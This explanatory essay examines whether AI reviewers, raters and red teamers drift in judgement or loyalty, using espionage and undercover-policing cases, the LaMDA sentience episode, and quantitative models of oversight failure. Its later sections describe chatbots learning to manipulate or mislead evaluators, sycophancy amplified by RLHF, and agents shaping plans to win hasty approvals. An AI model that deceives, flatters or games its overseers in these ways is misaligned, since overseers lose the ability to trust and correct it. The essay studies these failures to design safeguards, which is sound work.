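Two other KGB officers changed in similar ways. Nikolai Khokhlov, whom the agency sent to West Germany in 1954 to organise the killing of an émigré leader, refused to do it. In an interview translated by The Chekist Monitor (2020), a blog about Soviet intelligence, he said he was influenced by his wife and by émigré documents that his superiors had given him to review. Vasili Mitrokhin, an archivist, secretly copied KGB files for years and later took his notes to Britain. CIA's *Review The Spy in the Archive* (2025), a review of Gordon Corera's biography of him, describes how the KGB's lies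 enraged him and the dissident writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn inspired him. He also had a personal grievance. Publishers Weekly's *The Spy in the Archive* notes that the KGB moved him to the archives after he mishandled an assignment at the 1956 Olympics.

Of the three men, Mitrokhin did the work most like a reviewer's, since he handled documents in bulk for years, but the documents were his own employer's. All three learned things about the KGB that would have troubled many people who had never read a dissident's book. Someone reviewing an AI model's output could likewise lose faith in the developer after seeing how the model behaves before release, without coming to agree with anything the model wrote.

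### An FBI linguist who married her target

Daniela Greene changed sides much faster, in less than six months. She was a German-speaking contract linguist for the FBI and had held a top-secret clearance since 2011. In January 2014 the bureau assigned her to investigate Denis Cuspert, a former Berlin rapper who recruited for the Islamic State, and on 27 June they married in Syria, according to FOX 13 News' *Ex-FBI translator marries ISIS fighter she was ordered to investigate*.

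She also told Cuspert that he was under investigation. But after about two months in Syria she "had a change of heart" and returned to the United States, where authorities arrested her, according to DW's *US TV reports case of FBI translator who married German rapper-turned-jihadist* (2017). She pleaded guilty to making false statements involving international terrorism and received a two-year prison sentence, according to a Guardian report republished by the South China Morning Post.

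Greene may have been drawn to Cuspert, to his cause, or to an escape from her life at home. Love alone may not explain the case, because Cuspert was a professional recruiter, and a recruiter's personal attention is part of the persuasion. Greene quickly changed her mind, which makes a deep religious or political conversion less likely but does not rule out a shallow one that ended when she saw Syria. Her motives are harder to determine because the details of her cooperation with prosecutors remain sealed, according to ABC7 Chicago's *FBI translator goes rogue, marries ISIS terrorist*, a republished CNN investigation.

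Greene and Cuspert, the man she was watching, could reply to each other, so he could tailor what he told her. A moderator who only watches Cuspert's videos receives the same message as thousands of other people. Among AI reviewers, red teamers are the most exposed to tailored messages, because the model's answers respond to whatever they have just written.

### Handlers who protected their informants

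An intelligence handler recruits a source, meets them regularly and judges whether their information is reliable. The handler has to win the source's trust without becoming too trusting in return. The FBI agent James J. Smith trusted a source too much for 18 years.

*A Review of the FBI's Handling and Oversight of FBI Asset Katrina Leung* (US Justice Department Inspector General, 2006) describes how Smith, an FBI agent, handled Leung, a Los Angeles businesswoman with contacts in the Chinese government. He recruited her in 1982 and soon began an affair with her. The FBI paid her more than $1.7 million in fees and expenses. In 1991 another agent recognised her voice on a recording in which she used a false name to speak to a Chinese intelligence officer. When Smith confronted her, she admitted passing on information, but he went on handling her until he retired in 2000. Meanwhile, she was copying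 classified papers that he brought to her house.

Smith pleaded guilty to concealing the affair and received probation. A judge dismissed the main charges against Leung because of prosecutorial misconduct, and she later pleaded guilty to lesser ones. No court found that Smith had meant to help China, and he probably hadn't. He sided with one person and kept believing she was mainly working for him. In the terms used for reviewers, his sensitivity to bad information from Leung collapsed, but his views on Chinese espionage may not have changed.

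Leung's FBI handler had reasons to protect her besides their affair. She was among the bureau's most valued sources on China, and he shared the credit for her success. Admitting in 1991 that she had deceived him would have cast doubt on nine years of his reports. The agent who recognised her voice was also having an affair with her, which gave him a reason to keep quiet. Returning inspectors may be committed to their earlier judgements, as the handler was to his reports.

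Career and friendship are even harder to separate in the case of John Connolly, an FBI agent in Boston. His informant James "Whitey" Bulger led a gang in South Boston, where the two had grown up in the same housing project. Connolly liked to recall that Bulger had once bought him an ice cream. From 1975 Bulger supplied information about the Italian Mafia, then the bureau's priority in the city, and Connolly's reputation rose with the Mafia cases that followed.

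In return, Connolly protected Bulger. In 1999 a federal judge, Mark Wolf, found after long hearings that agents had repeatedly leaked information to Bulger and his partner Stephen Flemmi. A jury convicted Connolly of racketeering and obstruction of justice in 2002, partly because he had warned Bulger of a coming indictment. The warning allowed Bulger to flee, and he stayed free for 16 years. In 2008 a Florida jury convicted Connolly of second-degree murder for the killing of a businessman who might have testified against the gang. In *Everything Secret Degenerates* (2004), the House Committee on Government Reform treated the bureau's use of murderers as informants in Boston as an institutional failure that went well beyond one agent.

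Connolly's supervisor, John Morris, admitted taking $7,000 from Bulger. Flemmi testified that he and Bulger had paid Connolly about $235,000. Connolly has denied this, and Flemmi was a convicted murderer cooperating with the authorities. If the payments began after Connolly was already protecting the gang, they may have rewarded loyalty that had another cause. Connolly's childhood connection to Bulger came before the job, so prolonged exposure cannot have created all of that loyalty.

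Career motives apply to AI reviewers more readily than bribery does. A reviewer who has spent a year arguing that a model is safe, and whose standing depends on having been right, has a reason to explain away the first sign of trouble. An outsider might read this as affection for the model, even if the reviewer felt none.

### Undercover officers who lived with the people they watched

Undercover police have the most intense exposure of any overseers, because they live among their targets and pretend to share their beliefs. In *Undercover* (1988), the sociologist Gary Marx explains why this can change them: the officer has to be likeable to the people under investigation, sees little of colleagues and family, and gets approval mostly for playing the false role well. Officers may also find their targets kinder or more ordinary than their briefing suggested. Marx describes a Californian policeman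 who rode with the Hells Angels for 18 months. His work led to many arrests, but he drank and took drugs heavily, could not settle back into routine police work, resigned, and went to prison for bank robberies.

That officer took on the group's way of living while still helping to convict its members. The false role can also outlast the assignment in less dramatic ways. *Dissociative-type identity disturbances in undercover agents* (Girodo, Deck and Morrison, 2002) examines agents whose invented identity resurfaced when they didn't want it to. Something similar happened to Li, the Phoenix moderator who repeated offensive jokes at the grocery store.

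The British case is rare in covering an entire unit instead of one notorious officer. From 1968 to 2008, the Special Demonstration Squad, a secret section of the Metropolitan Police, placed officers in political groups, usually for several years at a time. A second national unit did similar work from 1999. The government set up the Undercover Policing Inquiry in 2015 after revelations about both units. In its 2023 interim report, which covers the years up to 1982, the inquiry concluded that the squad's results had not justified its methods.

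Of the about 140 officers who served in the two units, at least 20 are known to have had sexual relationships under their false identities. The women concerned have described serious harm. Most of these officers apparently kept sending in their reports, which suggests that closeness does not reliably make officers change sides. Bob Lambert, who infiltrated animal rights groups in the 1980s and fathered a child with an activist, went on to help run the squad. His case shows that an officer can remain loyal to his employer even after years of intimacy.

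Some officers did change, in different ways:

- Mike Chitty infiltrated animal rights activists in the 1980s. After his deployment ended, he secretly went back to spend time with the friends he had made, as the journalists Rob Evans and Paul Lewis describe in their 2013 book on the squad. He seems to have missed the people more than the cause.
- Jim Boyling married an activist he had met while undercover, and had two children with her.
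- Peter Francis infiltrated anti-racist groups in the 1990s. Years later he revealed that superiors had wanted him to find information to discredit the family of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager murdered by racists.
- Mark Kennedy spent seven years among environmental activists. In 2011 prosecutors dropped a case against six of them after the defence learned of his role and said that he had offered to help. He later worked for a private security firm.

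Francis, like Orekhov, objected to what his employer was doing. Chitty and Boyling formed attachments. Kennedy's motives are difficult to judge because his cover had just collapsed when he said he sympathised with the people he had deceived, and he may have had several reasons to say so.

A red teamer who plays an extremist for an afternoon should be better protected than an undercover officer, because they go home to friends who know their real name and the extremist they talk to is a language model. But undercover officers also have supervisors who expect them to identify with the people they watch and can look for signs of it, while few companies would think to ask a tester whether they had started to enjoy the role.

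### A Google engineer who thought a chatbot was a person

In the best-known AI case, a tester ended up siding with the model against the company. Nitasha Tiku (2022) reported it in the Washington Post article *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*. In autumn 2021, Google software engineer Blake Lemoine began talking to LaMDA, the company's unreleased chatbot system, to check whether it produced discriminatory or hateful speech. While they were discussing religion, he noticed that it talked about its rights and personhood, and he pressed further. In April 2022 he gave executives a document arguing that LaMDA was sentient, meaning that it had feelings and experiences of its own.

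Google's managers looked into the claim and rejected it. Lemoine invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA, and he went public in June after the company put him on leave. Before he lost access to his account, he sent colleagues a message asking them to look after LaMDA while he was away. Google dismissed him in July for breaking its confidentiality rules.

His case best fits identification, of the four ways a reviewer can change, but it also shows some adoption. The chatbot changed his mind about one of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, under which a robot must protect its own existence unless this conflicts with human orders or safety. Nothing suggests that he came to accept any of the hateful speech he was testing for. He didn't stand to gain money or a promotion, and he lost his job.

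His earlier beliefs probably mattered a great deal. Lemoine grew up in a conservative Christian family, was ordained as a mystic Christian priest and had studied the occult. He told Tiku that he had reached his conclusion as a priest, not a scientist, and then tried to run experiments to support it. Someone who already believes that souls can exist in unexpected places needs less evidence to conclude that a chatbot has one. Lemoine became convinced after at most about half a year of conversations, but another tester might have taken far longer or never been convinced.

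Google replied that its ethicists and technologists had reviewed Lemoine's concerns and that the evidence did not support them. A spokesman, Brian Gabriel, added that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked with LaMDA and that the company knew of nobody else who had made such claims. His figure is almost the only one available for estimating how often testers change sides. If "hundreds" means 300, one case gives a rate of 0.3%, with a 95% interval from about 0.01% to 1.8%. Other employees may have privately agreed with Lemoine but stayed quiet, particularly after they saw what happened to him, and most had probably spent less time with the system than he had.

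Whether Lemoine was mistaken is harder to judge than the company's reply suggests, because there is no agreed test for sentience. In *Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers put the chance that the language models of the time were conscious at under 10%, because they lacked several features that leading theories of consciousness call for, such as unified agency. But he took the question seriously and thought later systems might well be better candidates. On that view, Lemoine was badly overconfident, but his claim was not absurd.

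LaMDA had learned from human writing, in which people often describe their feelings, so it would have produced moving accounts of an inner life whether or not it had one. Lemoine also asked leading questions. In one, he told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know that it was sentient. When Tiku asked the chatbot whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine said it had told her what she wanted to hear because she had never treated it like a person. He does not seem to have applied that explanation to his own conversations, where it fits at least as well. His evidence would have looked much the same if LaMDA felt nothing, so he was wrong to be certain, even if someone eventually shows that such systems have experiences.

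Chatbots have become far more fluent since 2022, and testers spend longer with them. Developers can train a model to deny having feelings, which would prevent some of these cases but wouldn't show whether the denial is true. An employer should therefore be careful about treating belief in a model's sentience as a sign that a tester is unfit. Checking whether the tester still reports the model's faults would be more informative.

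### How rare such cases are

We know about all these people because something went wrong or because someone admired what they did. A KGB captain who read the same banned books for 20 years and kept arresting people would not have been the subject of a documentary. The publisher of Jallot's book calls Orekhov the only KGB officer to move from repressing dissidents to supporting them, but this is a publisher's claim, and officers who helped without getting caught would not appear in any record. Even if there were dozens of them, they would be a small share of the officers who read forbidden literature for their job.

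These cases are also selected for making good stories. Former Soviet officers could earn money by publishing accounts of their disenchantment, and an account of being converted by forbidden books sells better than one about a quarrel over promotion. Greene had an incentive to seem remorseful in court, and Connolly had an incentive to seem loyal to the bureau. None of the officers recorded their opinions before starting the job, so there is no baseline for measuring whether the work changed them.

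Research on espionage comes closest to supplying a rate. Katherine Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017) covers 209 public cases of Americans who spied against their country, or about three a year, collected by the US Defense Department's Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC). About 4.2 million people were eligible for access to classified information in 2015. If that figure had been constant, there would have been about 0.7 known cases a year for every million people with access, or about one for every 46,000 careers of 30 years.

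This is a very rough estimate. It omits spies who were never caught or whose cases stayed secret, and it includes some people who had no clearance. If only a tenth of cases came to light, the rate would still be about one in 4,600 careers. But most people with a clearance don't spend their days watching an adversary, so the rate among those who do could be much higher. Espionage is also an extreme outcome, and for every officer who passes secrets, there may be many who only grow sympathetic and do their work a little worse.

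PERSEREC's researchers sort motives into categories such as money, divided loyalties, resentment of the employer, coercion, excitement and a wish to please someone. Many spies had more than one motive. In *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), Herbig found that motives had shifted since 1990. About 80% of the spies since then had received no payment, and divided loyalties had become more important. People with divided loyalties often had relatives or other ties abroad before they saw any secret documents. Two thirds of the spies since 1990 had volunteered, so a foreign service had not spent months winning them over.

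These findings count against exposure as the usual cause of changed loyalties. They fit better with the explanation that people bring an attachment, a grievance or a need for money to the job and act on it when they get the opportunity. Connolly and Lemoine fit that pattern, Mitrokhin partly does, and Orekhov seems not to. PERSEREC's *Espionage by the Numbers* adds that about a quarter of known American spies had gone through a personal crisis, such as a divorce or a death, in the months before they began. This is consistent with the suggestion that stress made the Phoenix moderators more open to conspiracy theories. But many people divorce every year, and without a comparison group we can't tell how unusual the figure is.

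The time people took to change also varies too much to support a simple account in which exposure changes them gradually. Greene changed within six months and Orekhov after about five years, while Smith began his affair soon after he met Leung. If the cases had one cause that grew with hours of contact, we would expect fewer early changes.

### Warning signs that supervisors missed

In most of these cases, somebody had seen a sign of trouble. Greene told her FBI supervisor on 11 June 2014 that she was going to Germany to visit family, VICE News reports, and married Cuspert 16 days later. ClearanceJobs, a trade website that examined the court documents, lists the false travel plans first among the ways she broke the bureau's trust. The documents also say that only Greene monitored one of Cuspert's online accounts. She would have found it very hard to arrange the wedding through those messages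 if a colleague had been reading them too.

The FBI had a much clearer warning about Leung. After the recording surfaced in 1991, headquarters largely left Smith to resolve the problem, though he had the most to lose. He later became supervisor of the office's China squad while continuing to handle Leung, so he was in effect overseeing his own work, which separation of duties exists to prevent. In Boston, state police suspected as early as 1980 that someone had exposed their bugging of a garage Bulger used, but Connolly's supervisor was taking Bulger's money.

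The KGB had less evidence. Orekhov's superiors knew that he read banned books and reasonably saw nothing wrong with it, because officers who investigated dissidents had to know what the dissidents wrote. A run of searches that found nothing would have been stronger evidence than his reading. In AI testing, the equivalent might be a model that does suspiciously well whenever a particular tester examines it.

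Colleagues often notice changes before managers do, but may not report them. In the PERSEREC study *Improving Supervisor and Co-Worker Reporting of Information of Security Concern*, Wood and Marshall-Mies (2003) found that people were willing to report a clear breach of security rules but much more reluctant to report a colleague's drinking, debts or emotional problems. This was partly because they saw no obvious connection to security and did not want to harm someone who needed help.

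Their reluctance is easier to defend than it looks in hindsight, because most people who show a warning sign are harmless. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 reviewers have changed sides, and that a warning sign appears in 80% of them and 5% of the others. Then 8 reviewers who had changed sides and about 500 who hadn't would show the sign, so fewer than 2% of those showing it would have changed sides. Rule-breaking is a poor sign for the same reason. When the Justice Department's Inspector General checked 120 FBI informant files in 2005, 87% contained at least one violation of the guidelines, but very few of those handlers can have sided with their informants as Connolly did.

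Concealment is probably more telling than strong opinions or signs of stress. Greene lied about her trip, Smith hid his affair, and Connolly hid what he was telling Bulger. Lemoine instead put his view of LaMDA in a document for executives two months before he spoke to the press. Google could see what he believed and why, and could have given his testing work to someone else while it considered his argument.

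## From one changed reviewer to a failing oversight pipeline, and the safeguards

One changed reviewer may do little harm if a colleague checks the same items. An oversight pipeline runs from the AI's output, through automated filters and human judgements, to a decision or new training data. A bad item gets through only if every check fails. But colleagues who read the same material may change in the same way, which would make a second check much less useful than it seems.

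### When two reviewers miss the same items

Suppose two reviewers check every item, and the company blocks an item if either of them flags it. Each reviewer misses 10% of the bad items. If their misses are independent, only 1% of the bad items get past both. Suppose months of exposure then raise each reviewer's miss rate to 20%. If their misses are still independent, 4% of the bad items get past both, but if their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12% do.

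For two reviewers with the same miss rate m and a correlation ρ between their misses, the share of bad items that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

The term m² is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and ρm(1 − m) is the extra overlap from stumbling over the same items. With m = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, that gives 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12. These are the four combinations:

| | Independent misses | Correlation of 0.5 |
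|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer misses 10% | 1% | 5.5% |
| Each reviewer misses 20% | 4% | 12% |

A single shared belief could produce a correlation of 0.5. Suppose both reviewers have come to accept a false claim that appears in one ninth of the bad items. They let all of those through and, as before, each independently misses 10% of the rest. Each reviewer then misses 20% of the bad items, and 12% get past both.

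Nobody has measured the correlation between exposed reviewers' misses. Fresh reviewers' misses are probably correlated too, because some items are hard for everyone, so the starting figure of 1% is probably too low.

Many companies check quality by measuring how often reviewers agree, which would not detect this problem. In the example, the two reviewers disagree about 18% of the bad items at the start and 16% after both have changed. Agreement improves slightly, even though twelve times as many bad items get past both reviewers.

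### Why a decline goes unnoticed

Seeded test items are the obvious way to spot a decline, but a company needs many of them. It needs about 200 bad test items in each of two periods to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 80%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. Detecting a fall from 90% to 87% takes about 1,800 in each period.

How long this takes depends on how many items the reviewer sees each day. Each period requires 200 bad test items to detect the larger decline and 1,800 to detect the smaller one. If one item in a hundred is a bad test item, a moderator who reviews 3,000 items a day sees 200 of them in about seven shifts and 1,800 in 60. A rater who reads 100 answers a day would need 200 working days to see 200 and about seven years to see 1,800.

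Pooling a team's results is faster but hides individual declines. If 5 of 50 raters fall from 90% to 60%, the team's average falls only to 87%. The company would need the full 1,800 items per period to detect that drop, and even then would not know which raters had declined. The choice of items also matters, because the two reviewers in the example would score 90% both times if no test item contained the claim they had come to accept.

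*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes nine annotators in a public set of image labels who passed the official attention checks although their accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions. Mou and colleagues chose these nine because their accuracy fell, so chance may explain part of the drop. Still, attention checks seem better at catching people who have stopped trying than people who have become somewhat less accurate.

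Judgement also varies within a day. Mou and colleagues cite a workshop in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. The radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. A swing that large could hide a slow change in a reviewer or be mistaken for one, so a company should compare test results from the same time of day.

Mou and colleagues propose software that tracks an expert's recent record and keeps cases away from them when their accuracy dips. In simulations, which included hate speech detection, this made the combined system more accurate than software that assumed the expert's accuracy was constant. But someone has to check whether the expert's recent decisions were right, and a checker who shares the expert's mistaken belief would approve the decisions based on it.

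### How changed judgements get into a model

A wrong label used to train a model can affect everything the model later produces, not just the item that was mislabeled. Lin and colleagues raise this concern about moderators, whose decisions also train the software that flags posts for review.

In RLHF, raters compare a chatbot's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to score well with the reward model. The raters' choices are the reward model's only source of information about the truth, so if raters have come to accept flattery or a false claim, it learns to score such answers highly.

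Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, explain why changes that raters share do not cancel out, even with many raters. Suppose unaffected raters are evenly split between two answers, and affected raters are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the first. If affected raters supply a fifth of the labels, the first answer wins 53% of comparisons. Collecting more labels reduces the effect of random mistakes, but here it only gives a more precise estimate of 53%.

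A reward model that fits this figure exactly scores the first answer higher by ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. Training then multiplies the odds of the chatbot choosing that answer over the other by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. With λ = 1, the odds rise by 13%. With λ = 0.1, they more than triple, so a chatbot that used to give the two answers equally often would now give the first about 77% of the time. The formula describes ideal training, and real training may shift the odds much less.

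Shared working conditions also make such a shift harder to measure. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between judgements within a group is 0.1, their labels provide about as much information as those of 48 independent raters.

All these values are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that raters under sustained strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation, but they have no direct evidence of this. They predict that the preference would grow with a rater's cumulative exposure, which only someone with the companies' records could check. Their hypothesis would be weaker if raters' choices stayed stable over time after accounting for changes in topics, models and instructions.

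Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the same mechanism for a bias raters may have from the start, a preference for answers that agree with the user. To a first approximation, training makes a chatbot more agreeable if the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average score. In their computational experiments, such score differences were common and changed the chatbot's behaviour in every configuration they considered. They also derive the smallest correction that would stop the increase, a penalty on agreement. A developer could apply a similar correction to other traits, but would first have to know which trait the raters had started to over-reward.

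In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on approval ratings from simulated users. The chatbots learned to give harmful answers to users who rewarded such answers, even when only 2% of users did, and behaved well with the rest. Because the users were simulated, the experiments show that this kind of training can produce such behavior, but not how often it does.

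Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to exploit in this way. A chatbot usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer, so it can learn only what works on raters in general. One rater with odd views should therefore have little influence, but a shift shared by many raters could have a lot. Raters who chat with the model themselves are an exception, since their messages reveal something about them.

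*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is often cited as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. In this earlier experiment, human evaluators approved more answers after the model's RLHF training, although the answers were correct no more often. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24 percentage points on a reading task and 18 on a programming task.

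These figures are probably too high. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut most of the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answers, and that the reward model did not see the stories. When they fixed this in one of the reading setups and switched to a newer model, training raised the share of correct answers from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluations, and they accept that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead. In any case, the evaluators in the original experiment had not changed but were judging different answers.

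A commercial product went wrong in a similar way in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one likely contributor was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt "slightly off", but the company went ahead because the users who tried it liked it.

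The testers' judgement was apparently still sound, but the company overruled it. Testers who had worked for months with increasingly flattering versions might not have felt the same unease, though no one has good experimental evidence on whether people overlook such a slow decline.

### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues make the much broader claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" when people supervise AI agents. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less they know about what it is doing, so they are least prepared when they most need to step in.

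Mitchell and colleagues add a feedback loop. A tired overseer approves a plan because it reads fluently. If the developer counts that approval as a success in training, the agent may learn to write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which makes the next hasty approval more likely. This can happen without anyone intending it whenever a developer measures approval but wants careful scrutiny.

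The evidence for this claim comes from decades of research on automation, early studies of people who use AI, and developers' own accounts, not from a new experiment. Most of it concerns attention and skill, so even if the claim is entirely right, it does not follow that overseers come to believe what they oversee.

Some of their remedies are for the developers of agents, who can have users record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, ask them which assumption their approval rests on, or group related actions so that people review them together. Employers can schedule breaks, have staff practise the task without AI, and make sure that the person who approves an output does not benefit from its approval. They can also watch for warning signs, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is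 workplace surveillance, that an employer could reuse the data to evaluate performance, and that a measure tends to become less useful once people work towards it.

These are proposals, and at least one of them, having reviewers record their own answers first, may not protect against slow change. People in Glickman and Sharot's face task did this and still took on the AI's bias.

Breaks, audits and planted errors do not rely on overseers to notice their own decline, which is an advantage because people are poor judges of how much an AI has influenced them.

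Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that people using a search engine assess documents, whereas people using an agent have to authorise actions while a plan is already under way. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Anthropic's usage records cannot show whether people adapt, because they compare experienced users with new ones and do not follow the same people over time.

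Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. One reply is that they would help somewhat, but a person needs attention and skill to use an explanation, and a wrong explanation can anchor the reader's judgment. A better interface also wouldn't help someone at the end of too long a shift.

The most far-reaching objection is that well-aligned AI will not need human oversight. Mitchell and colleagues respond that no one has demonstrated such AI, and that training on human preferences cannot make up for poor oversight if the same worn-down people supply the preferences. They conclude that developers should check approvals against an independent measure of quality. Their reply is convincing for models trained on human ratings. It is weaker for models trained on AI feedback, although, as they note, human feedback also has less chance to correct those models.

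### What the EU's AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Providers must supply the system in a way that enables overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
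- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- intervene or stop the system.

Automation bias is the only change in the overseer's judgement that the article names. It does not mention overseers who come to believe false outputs, need more evidence before they object, or side with the system. The general requirement that people be able to oversee the system "effectively" arguably covers these changes, because someone who has adopted the system's errors cannot do that. But the article does not require companies to test for them.

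Awareness may also be too weak a remedy. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, people who noticed that the AI made mistakes still copied some of them.

Article 14 requires a second person only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The article covers systems in use, so it offers little to raters who label training data or red teamers who test a model before release. It applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

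### What each safeguard offers

No one has run a months-long test of any of the following safeguards on AI reviewers, so the ratings rely on shorter experiments and on evidence from other professions.

| Safeguard | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first question | Good within a session, weaker for claims reviewers cannot check | Low if occasional, high for every item |
| Feedback on true answers | Mixed: corrects beliefs but can increase misses | High, because someone must establish the truth |
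| Seeded test items | Good for measurement, promising for detection | Moderate |
| Beliefs measured before the job | Needed to detect change, no evidence that it prevents it | Low, but intrusive |
| Rotation | Moderate for inspectors, mixed for financial auditors | Moderate, because familiarity is useful |
| Fresh second reviewers | Mixed in experiments, strong in theory | High for every item, moderate for a sample |
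| Limits on conversation and output length | Mixed, from single conversations | Low to moderate |
| Separating those who talk to the system from those who decide | No direct test | Moderate |

The accuracy-first question removed the effect of repetition on false headlines among moderators at TaskUs. At five seconds an item, however, asking it about every item would take more than four hours of a 3,000-item shift. Lin and colleagues suggest asking it only occasionally, even when the moderator's task is not to judge accuracy. Asking it about one item in 50 would take five minutes a shift, but it is unclear whether that would protect moderators when they read the other 49.

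People who get feedback that a claim was false are less likely to believe it later. But when bad items are rare, feedback after every decision mostly confirms that reviewers were right to pass an item. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in a bag. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.80 standard deviations. The shift was about 0.97 larger in studies that gave feedback after every answer. Sensitivity hardly changed.

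The true effects may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest ones. The results also differ from those of the experiments with coloured dots, in which people without feedback became more willing to report rare targets. In visual search, a lack of feedback generally made people less reluctant to report a target, but did not reliably make them eager to. Looking for one false sentence in a long answer is probably closer to visual search, while deciding whether an answer is flattering is closer to sorting dots.

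Periodic feedback summaries might correct beliefs without raising the threshold as much. Caruso and colleagues found no additional shift when summaries came after a block of work, but all six results came from one publication. They also describe a mammography experiment in which exaggerated feedback about misses made people flag too much. An employer who tried that would be misleading its reviewers. Timing matters too, since *How one block of trials influences the next* found that people who got feedback while disease was rare stayed reluctant to report it in the next block.

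The larger obstacle is that feedback requires a known answer, which a company has only for items it has audited or planted. Airports already plant items by using software to project images of weapons or bombs onto X-rays of real luggage, and screeners learn at once whether they caught a fake threat. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, many airports use this both to measure performance and to make threats less rare to screeners.

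Planted items may also improve detection. In Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, and only one display in ten contained a T. Adding 50 displays with feedback to a block of 250 helped them find more of the real targets without increasing false alarms. Later experiments suggested this happened because targets seemed more common, not just because of the feedback.

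The benefit depended on how closely the planted targets matched the real ones. When students searched for both T and O, they improved more on whichever letter the researchers planted more often. A company that plants crude insults may therefore do little to help reviewers notice subtle manipulation. It would also have to keep adding new kinds of test items as models change. Planting falsehoods also exposes reviewers to them, so the company should tell reviewers afterwards which claims were false.

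Before new reviewers start, a short, cheap survey could measure their belief in claims they are likely to see on the job and in similar claims they are not. If belief later rose only for the first group of claims, that would suggest the review queue was the cause. But questions about politics or religion are intrusive, and employees may not answer honestly if their manager can see the answers. An outside researcher who reported only team averages would reduce both problems, but the averages would not show who had changed.

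Rotation is the safeguard with the best support from real work. In Florida, inspectors found more violations at restaurants they had not inspected before. But changing the partner in charge of a financial audit made little difference on average. A company could keep some of the benefits of familiarity by rotating one member of a team at a time.

The calculation with two reviewers shows why a second reviewer should come from outside. If one reviewer has changed and misses 20% of bad items, and a fresh reviewer independently misses 10%, together they miss 2%, compared with 12% for two reviewers who have changed in the same way. Restoring both miss rates to 10% but leaving the correlation between the reviewers' misses at 0.5 would lower the 12% only to 5.5%.

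A second reviewer also creates more false alarms. If each reviewer independently flags 10% of good items by mistake, and the company blocks whatever either of them flags, it blocks 19% of good items. Becker and colleagues describe conflicting results on whether having two people search reduces misses of rare targets, and note that using two people may be too expensive. A company could reserve second reviews for decisions with serious consequences and a random sample of the rest, and hide the first reviewer's verdict so that it does not influence the second reviewer.

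Some evidence supports limiting the length of AI outputs. In one experiment, an AI held to human length and pace was no more persuasive than well-prepared debaters, but in another, halving the length of an AI's replies had no detectable effect. Shorter outputs would at least give reviewers more time for each claim. For red teamers, a strict limit on conversation length could be a mistake, since some faults may appear only after many exchanges. Several people could instead share a long test, so that each handles only part of the conversation.

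No one has directly tested whether separating testers from decision makers helps, but the reasoning is plausible. A model can tailor its replies to the tester, but not to a decision maker who never talks to it. A transcript could still persuade the decision maker, so they should see the evidence for each fault as well. They should also hear the tester's general impression, because at OpenAI the vague unease of a few testers turned out to be a better guide than users' ratings.
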